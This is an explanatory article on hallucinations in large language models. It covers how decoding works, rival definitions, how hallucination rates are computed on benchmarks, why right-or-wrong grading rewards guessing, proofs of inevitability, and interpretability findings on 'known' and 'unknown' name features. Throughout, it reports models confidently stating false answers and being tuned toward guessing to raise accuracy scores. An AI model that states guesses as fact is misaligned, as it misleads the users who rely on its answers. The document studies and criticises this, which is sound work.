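# Hallucinations in large language models: what they are, why they arise, and whether to act before or after the answer is written

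## How a language model writes an answer and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers fit its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people ask such a model questions. Most of what the model writes is fluent, and much of it is right. Researchers and journalists call output that is fluent but wrong a hallucination.

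Air Canada's support chatbot, for instance, told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the ticket date. The airline's actual policy did not allow requests after booking, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the company to pay damages. The next year, Deloitte had to correct an A$440,000 report for the Australian government that cited nonexistent academic papers and attributed a made-up quotation to a court judgment. Neither error is obvious from the text. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out that older language models made their mistakes in visibly broken prose, which any reader could catch. Newer models write fluently, so readers no longer have that warning sign.

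### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's list using information from the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel in a single pass, so it has computed a hidden state for every prompt token at every layer before it writes the first word of its answer.

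From the last token's final hidden state the model computes a logit, a raw score, for each token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Llama 3). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose the prompt is "The bridge opened in", only three years are serious candidates, and each year is a single token. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for 1931, 1932 and 1935 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% when T is 1. Greedy decoding always picks 1931. Sampling picks each year according to its probability, so it returns 1932 or 1935 about one time in three. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of 1931 to 87%, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Temperature matters when comparing published results. *Intelligence Benchmarking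 Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, prescribes temperature 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for models that reason at length before answering, unless the developer recommends something else.

After the chosen token is added to the text, the model runs again and produces new logits, reusing stored results for everything it has already processed. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer or reaches a length limit.

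No step in the loop checks whether the sentence is true. The probabilities measure only which token is likely to come next, and 1931 can be likely because many documents give that date, or merely because bridges in similar sentences tend to open around then. "I don't know" is generated the same way, so its first token is chosen or passed over according to how its logit compares with those of the years. The basic loop also can't remove a token once it is written, so 1931 becomes input for everything after it, and the model may go on to describe an opening ceremony to match. Brunello (2026) calls this snowballing in the survey chapter *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*.

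Many of the strongest current models first write a long stretch of intermediate reasoning, using the same loop, and then write the answer that the user sees. The reasoning may be thousands of tokens long, so for these models "before the answer" could mean before the reasoning begins or before the visible answer begins.

### Where a method can act

Alansari and Luqman divide the life of a model into six stages: data collection, architecture, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation, and inference, when the model answers a user. The first five are finished before anyone asks a question. When discussing methods against hallucination, it helps to treat those five as one stage and divide inference into several.

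| Moment | What there is to read | What a method can change |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Text, graded answers, feedback | The model's parameters |
| Before the first token | Hidden states of the prompt, and the first logits | Whether to answer at all, and by what route |
| At each token | The answer so far, its hidden states, the next logits | Which token comes next |
| After the last token | The finished answer, and any further answers sampled for comparison | Whether the answer stands, or needs repair or withdrawal |

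A pre-generation method acts after the model processes the prompt and before it generates the first output token. The model has to process the prompt anyway, so a small classifier that reads its hidden states (a probe) adds almost no computation. But a pre-generation method also has the least information to use, since there is no answer yet to check. Decoding-time methods work inside the generation loop and add computation at every step. A post-generation method can examine the actual claim and look it up, but by then the model has generated the whole answer, and if the chat window shows words as they arrive, the user may already have read them. Some post-generation checks ask the model for ten more answers to the same question, which means running the loop ten more times.

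Retrieval doesn't fit this sequence exactly, because it changes what the model reads. The system searches a document store and adds the results to the prompt before the model starts processing it. A system can also wait for a pre-generation warning, fetch documents only for questions that look risky, and then start again with the longer prompt.

### Definitions that disagree

The word "hallucination" entered language processing through machine translation, where, according to Brunello, researchers used it for output that read well in the target language but did not reflect the source sentence. Translations and summaries always have a source, so the older definitions are based on comparison with it. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, while an extrinsic error adds something that the source neither supports nor rules out. In Brunello's example, the source lists green, yellow and red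 as the colours of apples, so "The apples could only be blue" is an intrinsic error and "All apples are delicious!" is an extrinsic one.

Extrinsic additions can be true. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. That detail may well be accurate, but it still counts as a hallucination under this scheme because the reference text doesn't include it.

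The scheme fits chatbots poorly, because people mostly ask them questions without attaching a source. Both surveys therefore use a later division by Huang and colleagues (2023). A factuality error conflicts with facts about the world, as when a model names Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. A faithfulness error conflicts with the text in the prompt. In Brunello's example, a document gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres, or 1,083 feet, and the model reports 1,083 metres. Huang and colleagues' faithfulness category also includes failures to follow instructions, such as answering a question when the user wanted it translated, and contradictions within the model's own reasoning.

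A hypothetical example shows how much these definitions differ. A reporter writes in a newspaper article that a bridge opened in 1931, but it opened in 1932. The bridge took four years to build, but this is not in the article. A user gives a model the article and asks for a one-sentence summary.

| Summary | Against the world | Against the article |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | False | Faithful |
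| "The bridge opened in 1932." | True | Unfaithful (intrinsic error) |
| "After four years' work, the bridge opened in 1931." | Date false, building time true | Date faithful, building time unsupported (extrinsic error) |
| "The bridge opened in 1935." | False | Unfaithful (intrinsic error) |

The summary with 1932 passes a test of factuality but fails a test of faithfulness, and the reverse is true of the bare sentence with 1931. Attributing the date, as in "The article dates the opening to 1931", makes the sentence both true and faithful, though a grader that only looks for the correct year would mark it wrong.

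A broad definition of hallucination, fluent output that is false or lacks support in the source it should follow, covers all four summaries. That seems harsh for the bare sentence with 1931, since the model did what the user asked and the reporter made the mistake. A definition this broad is tolerable as long as every published hallucination figure comes with the exact test that produced it. It can also be unclear whether the output should follow the source. If the user attaches the same article and asks "When did the bridge open?", 1932 is an error if they wanted the article's answer but not if they wanted the right one, and the prompt may not settle which.

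The boundaries between the categories are unclear even in examples that specialists chose to illustrate them. Alansari and Luqman's example of a conflict with the context is a model that dates the *Mona Lisa* to the 17th century when given a passage stating that Leonardo da Vinci painted it. The passage contains no date, so only someone who knows when Leonardo lived can see a contradiction, which makes this also a factuality error. They list "Sarah Collins travelled to the planet Mars" under claims that nobody can verify, although anyone can refute it, since no human has been there. Their example of a logical inconsistency is the answer 50 to the sum 5+5x5, which is a false answer. These are minor objections to a careful survey, but two annotators who sort real answers into such categories will often face the same ambiguities.

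Outdated information also makes hallucination harder to define. Wang and colleagues (2023), in a scheme that Brunello reviews, list it among the causes of error. A model whose training text stops before an election will name the previous officeholder, which matches everything it learned but is no longer correct. Brunello concludes that the field still lacks a quantitative definition, a clear and measurable criterion that would settle disputed cases, and that detection is hard to put into practice without one. Fiction needs a separate exemption, because a user who asks for a bedtime story wants invented details such as a dragon. Alansari and Luqman use this difference in purpose to separate creativity from hallucination, though they concede that there is a grey zone between the two.

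"Confabulation" is a narrower term that detection researchers use for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change from one sample to the next. A model asked ten times where an obscure chemist was born may answer Lyon, then Ghent, then Turin, sounding equally confident each time. Asked about a popular myth that its training text repeats, it may give the same wrong answer all ten times. Both are factuality errors, but only the changing birthplaces are confabulations. The distinction matters in practice because a detector such as semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, can catch the changing birthplaces but will miss the repeated myth. In the bridge case, a model that faithfully copies 1931 from the article every time is not confabulating either.

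### The quarrel over the word

The psychiatric manual DSM-5, which Brunello quotes, defines hallucinations as "perception-like experiences that occur without an external stimulus". A language model answering a text question perceives nothing, so its errors cannot be hallucinations in this sense. Several critics of the term start from this point. The computer scientist Mary Shaw finds the usage "appalling". She objects that it treats software as a person and passes plain errors off as quirks. Förster and Skop add that technology companies have a motive to use the metaphor, because it helps them deflect responsibility for their products' output.

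A better objection to the word "hallucination" is that it suggests a malfunction. A person who hallucinates has departed from normal perception, but a model that writes 1931 when the truth is 1932 has run the same loop as when it gets a date right. People who hear the word may expect engineers to find a broken part. Some writers propose "mirage" instead, to stress that such outputs are the predictable result of training data and design.

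In *Ethics and Information Technology* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for the term "bullshit", which they use in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. They write that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs", so that even their true statements are true by accident. One reply is that indifference is also an attitude, so the term brings back the personification that critics wanted to remove. Another reply draws on evidence that probes can predict from a model's hidden states, better than chance, whether its answer will be wrong. If that signal reflects what the model has stored about the subject, "accident" is too strong a word for its correct answers. If it reflects only how hard the question looks, the charge is largely unaffected. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could also answer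 that a model is still indifferent to truth if the warning signal leaves its output unchanged.

Some people also favor "confabulation" as a general replacement. In neurology, it describes patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with inventions, without intending to deceive. It fits an invented birthplace better than "hallucination" does, because the fault is in recall, not perception. But it fits the misread height of the Eiffel Tower badly, still borrows from human illness, and can now be confused with the narrower technical sense. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have suggested "undesirable output", which avoids psychological terms but also covers rude replies and insecure code. None of these has displaced "hallucination". The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense of "hallucinate" in 2023, and researchers have built paper titles and benchmarks around the term.

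### What a hallucination rate divides by

Even if people agree on what counts as an error, a model's hallucination rate depends on which questions are in the denominator. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 40. Its hallucination rate is 10% of all questions, 16.7% of the 60 it attempted, and 20% of the 50 it did not answer correctly. All three figures are correct, but they have different uses. Someone planning a help desk may want to know how often a customer will get a false answer, which is 10%. A customer deciding how far to trust an answer on the screen needs the 16.7% figure, because it counts only the questions the model attempted. The 20% figure measures how often the model states something false instead of declining when it lacks the right answer.

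Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted, so correct answers are excluded. The current version dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response against a reference answer. The company also publishes accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the net score, incorrect answers lower it and abstentions count as neutral.

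With this denominator, the rate can rise as a model improves. If the model above learns the answers to 30 questions it used to decline, it now gets 80 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. It makes as many errors as before, but its rate rises from 20% to 50% because the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly has fallen from 50 to 20.

The published results give a real example of how much the choice matters. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported an accuracy of 39% for both Grok 4 and GPT-5, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. The other columns below are calculated from those rounded figures, ignoring partial answers. For Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, the calculation starts from its accuracy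 of 79% and its net score of 67, which together imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong.

| Model and test version | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (v1, 2025) | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-5, high effort (v1, 2025) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (v1, 2025) | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
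| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort (v1.1, 2026) | 79% | about 12% | about 13% | about 57% |

Among the 2025 models, Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark's own definition, but the highest when wrong answers are counted as a share of attempts. It declined to answer most of the questions it did not know, and when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Haiku on the benchmark's definition (roughly 57% versus 26%), but only about one in eight of its answers is wrong.

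Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis dropped questions that most models had mastered and the 600 it had made public, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version. Even so, the best scores have risen over a year. When the test first appeared, only three frontier models had a net score above zero, meaning more right answers than wrong ones. Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the harder set. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, comes second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

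Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis lists two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Its earlier leaderboard, for the first version of the test, had an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place at 1%. A 1% rate means that the model declined, or answered only in part, on 99 of every 100 questions it did not get right. A model can achieve that while knowing almost nothing. The Gemini figures are harder to dismiss, because Gemini 4 Carbon at its top effort setting is among the strongest models on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Whatever a model's accuracy, a 4% rate means that it gives wrong answers to at most about 4 in every 100 questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. Fable 5.2 gives more right answers per wrong one than the 2025 models did, but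 it still guesses on a good part of what it does not know.

How often a model guesses can also change between releases while its knowledge improves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 topped Artificial Analysis' overall ranking at the time, and that its hallucination rate had climbed to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. That ranking now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%, which is a small example of how grading can reward guessing.

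The test's questions are hard by design, and its makers removed the ones that models answer easily, so these percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use. The test also covers only recall, with one short answer per question. Faithfulness needs other tests, which usually count in other units. In Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, Artificial Analysis has three judge models check each finished piece of work against the case documents, and a single material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero. Counting by document is much stricter than counting by claim. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors fall independently, a memo with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong claim.

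## Why training and grading reward guessing

When language models don't know an answer, such as the year of an event, they often guess instead of writing "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation. Pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, produces false statements even when every sentence in that text is true. Post-training, in which developers turn the model into a useful assistant, does not remove all of them, because most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for admitting ignorance. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. A revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

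"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a birthday as its standard example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Recognising a valid statement and producing one

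The mathematical part of the argument shows that producing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from false text. Let V be the set of valid texts, including "I don't know", and E the set of plausible but false ones. The proof assumes that the training text contains nothing from E. Kalai and colleagues define a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are false texts picked uniformly at random from E.

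A language model can take this test without further training. It assigns a probability to every text, so the tester can count a text as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts, and as rejected otherwise. The theorem is:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false text, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it accepts and the total probability the training distribution assigns to the same texts.

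The proof treats the two possible mistakes separately. The first is accepting a false text, which means the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and generates it at that rate. The test includes that text with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second is rejecting valid texts. A calibrated model gives all the rejected texts together about as much probability as the training distribution does. Each valid text among them gets at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones get at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest of the probability must go to false texts.

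Suppose, for now, that a model has never seen a particular person's birthday and that the only possible responses are the 365 dates. One is valid and 364 are false. The model has no basis for preferring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one, and gets exactly half of the Is-It-Valid test wrong. The accepted set is empty, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is only slightly higher.

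A model that answers "I don't know" about this person makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because, if the training text always gives a date, putting all the probability on "I don't know" makes δ equal to 1, and the bound falls below zero.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pre-training, because pre-training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it sees. If the accepted texts had too much or too little probability as a group, scaling them all up or down would improve the model's training score, so a well-trained model should have little to gain from such scaling. A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it. They also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pre-training but matched it less well after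 reinforcement learning.

### Birthdays and the singleton rate

Pre-trained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn. Birthdays follow no such patterns, so a model has to guess any date it didn't learn from its training text. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how often a model will have to guess. This rate is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the researchers expect a pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

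In the proof, the errors fall on facts missing from the training data, and facts seen once are used only to estimate how many are missing. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone collects 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. The chance that the next mention concerns someone new is then about 20%. When asked about people missing from its training data, a calibrated model gives a date as often as the training text would, and the date is nearly always wrong. The model could remember every birthday it saw even once and still have this error rate. Kalai and colleagues construct an algorithm that does this, to show that the bound can't be much higher.

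The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts several terms from the singleton rate sr:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N can matter. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is just under 8%. With 100 million examples, it is 18%. So the rule that 20% singletons means 20% errors is a good approximation only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues report that a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

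Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a theorem connecting hallucination to facts that appear only once in the training text. One example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word should treat such sentences as likely, because people write them all the time, but a program that generates text from the same probabilities will make up facts of this kind. If half of such facts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. The 2025 paper adds prompts and the option to abstain, which the earlier theorem lacked. It also derives the result from classification, so the result applies to errors unrelated to rare facts as well.

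Letter counting is one of these. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. Errors also come from false training text and from problems that no practical computation can solve, such as decrypting a message without the key.

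Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Publications usually appear many times online, on authors' pages, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a pre-trained model to invent them, and suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. A model can fail to recall a fact that appears often in its training data, and the singleton rate doesn't explain such failures. It is therefore least useful for explaining errors like the made-up papers in Deloitte's report.

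### Why a guess never scores worse

Post-training reduces hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues attribute what remains to how tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a probability c of being right therefore earns c points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so these choices can favour guessing even if nobody trains on the tests.

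Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025, to see how common this grading is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so admitting ignorance may score lower than inventing something. Ten tests are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards' parent projects also includes questions for which "I don't know" is the right answer. Still, developers cite these ten tests when they announce models.

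Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this measure can't replace a count of false answers, because a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a perfect calibration score.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the test was meant to reward models that answer many questions correctly and few incorrectly,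 and it records separately whether a model attempted each question. But Kalai and colleagues say that people often quote its accuracy figure as the headline result.

A rerun for the *Nature* version shows where those two points come from. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, but its errors rose to 76.7%. Abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points, while right answers rose by fewer than 6 points and wrong answers by about 56. The model did not know the answers to most of the questions it had declined, but guessing at them still raised its accuracy score.

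The comparison also limits how much the grading argument can explain. OpenAI released a model that declines to answer half the questions on a well-known test at a time when nearly every major benchmark gave no credit for declining, so a developer can evidently choose to lose a few points of accuracy. Neither version of the paper reports training the same model under two grading rules, which would be the direct way to measure how much guessing the grading causes. The arithmetic proves that guessing raises scores on these tests. It is plausible that this is a main reason today's models guess, but Kalai and colleagues have not shown it.

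### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. For an answer with a probability c of being right, the expected score is:

c − (1 − c) · t/(1−t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 75% it expects nothing either way, and at 60% it expects to lose 0.6 points and should decline. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip. The formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

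| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The American SAT penalized wrong answers in earlier years, and some Indian entrance exams have too. Kalai and colleagues argue that models should be told the penalty, as students are, and that mainstream benchmarks should use it as well as special tests for hallucination. If the penalty is secret, a higher one favors more cautious models, and developers will argue about what level is fair. If the question states the penalty, one model can in principle do best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers. The right penalty also depends on the use, since a made-up capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an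 acronym.

The *Nature* version tested this on SimpleQA with four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. Each model answered the questions with and without a simple safeguard, in which it answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the score without the safeguard, then the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
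|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers all four models' scores under accuracy grading but raises them when a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. This reversal happens whether or not the question states the penalty, so it comes from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty mainly helps models without the safeguard; for example, Grok 4's score rises from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when the stated penalty is zero. That result is less impressive because they used a different procedure there, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

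At penalties of 3 and 9, all four plain models scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough if a model can't accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

### Where the argument stops

The lower bound applies to calibrated models, mostly those that have only been pre-trained. Post-training may lower the error rate by breaking calibration, for instance by teaching the model to abstain far more often than abstentions occur in its training text. When facts appear many times in that text, as national capitals do, the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any errors.

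Search also changes the problem. The singleton theorem assumes that nothing in the question gives away the answer, and a retrieved document that contains the answer breaks this assumption. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors that contradict a supplied text, since the answer can be checked against the text. But when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

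Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a test that states a confidence threshold differs a little from everyday use. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and declined leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1931, but check", and treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout.

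### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Several papers make the stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the usual proof. It numbers all possible models and all possible prompts, then defines a "true" answer to prompt 1 that differs from model 1's output, a "true" answer to prompt 2 that differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one prompt.

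The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers by a function constructed to differ from the models' outputs. That function has no connection to facts such as birthplaces or airline policies, and the proof guarantees only that each model makes at least one error.

Another of their theorems uses a real problem, deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can decide this for every program. If a model got only finitely many cases wrong, someone could correct them with a lookup table and have a program that decides them all, which is impossible. So the model must be wrong infinitely often. Its errors can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only 1,000 among the first million whole numbers. The theorem also requires the model to answer yes or no every time, so it doesn't apply to a model that may decline to answer.

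Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model cannot store unlimited arbitrary information, so it will always get some facts wrong if it has to answer. Again, this only rules out a model that answers everything correctly. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to anything else. Mohsin and colleagues would call such refusals incompleteness, and they are right that the system would make a poor chatbot. But a refusal is not a false statement, and counting it as a failure is the same convention that rewards guessing on benchmarks.

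The 2025 preprint cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, which shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. A developer can avoid false statements by giving up coverage. The proofs do not address how much coverage a good chatbot would have to give up, which is an empirical question.

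### Scoring in 2026

Some tests now deduct points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* cites Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason for its net score, which is the penalty rule at t = 0.5. Anthropic uses a similar net score on factual questions that its models must answer without web search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview, describes three tests scored this way. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, although accuracy alone would have shown an improvement.

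A penalty of 1 point per error is lenient, since a model gains on average by giving any answer that is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 3, the answers that earn Claude Fable 5.2 its net score of 67 from Artificial Analysis would score about 43. With a penalty of 9, they would score about −29, which is worse than the 0 a model would get by declining every question. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the question stated the higher penalty, so these figures reflect how it answers now more than the best it could score.

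These are specialised tests of factual recall. The 2025 proposal was to add stated penalties to the programming, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks that dominate model announcements, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh those benchmarks. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking gives hallucinations some weight, but neither it nor Anthropic's net score changes the score a model gets on a programming test when it says it could not fix the bug.

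## What goes wrong inside the model when it recalls a fact

Grading helps explain why a model guesses when it has no good answer. Whether it has one depends on what happens between the end of the question and the first word of the reply. The model may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but fail to produce it. It may also produce a different answer that is more strongly linked to something in the question. The reader gets a fluent false sentence in every case, but the model's hidden states can look quite different.

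*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on how models recall a fact successfully. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers add information about Obama to the hidden states of the name's tokens. In the middle layers, attention, which lets one token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens, carries this information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then pick out the requested attribute, his birthplace, and "Honolulu" gets the highest logit.

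### Names the model does not recognise

If a name is unfamiliar, the model has little information about it to carry forward. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a sign of this in Gemma 2, a family of small open models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

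They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction, or feature, tends to be active for one recognisable kind of input. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same features worked for all four types of name. In the smallest model, for example, the "known" feature is active on the film title *12 Angry Men* and the "unknown" feature on "20 Angry Men".

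These features affect what the model writes. Adding the "unknown" feature to the hidden states made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature also weakens later layers' attention to the name, which interferes with the second step of recall.

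The researchers found the features in the base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training, yet they influence refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning seems to have linked refusal to a signal that pre-training had already produced. However, the interventions were strong, adding vectors about twice as large as the hidden states, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models tested.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing that "Claude's default behavior is to decline". The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format activates by itself and an unfamiliar name strengthens. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known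 answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Without the chat format, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

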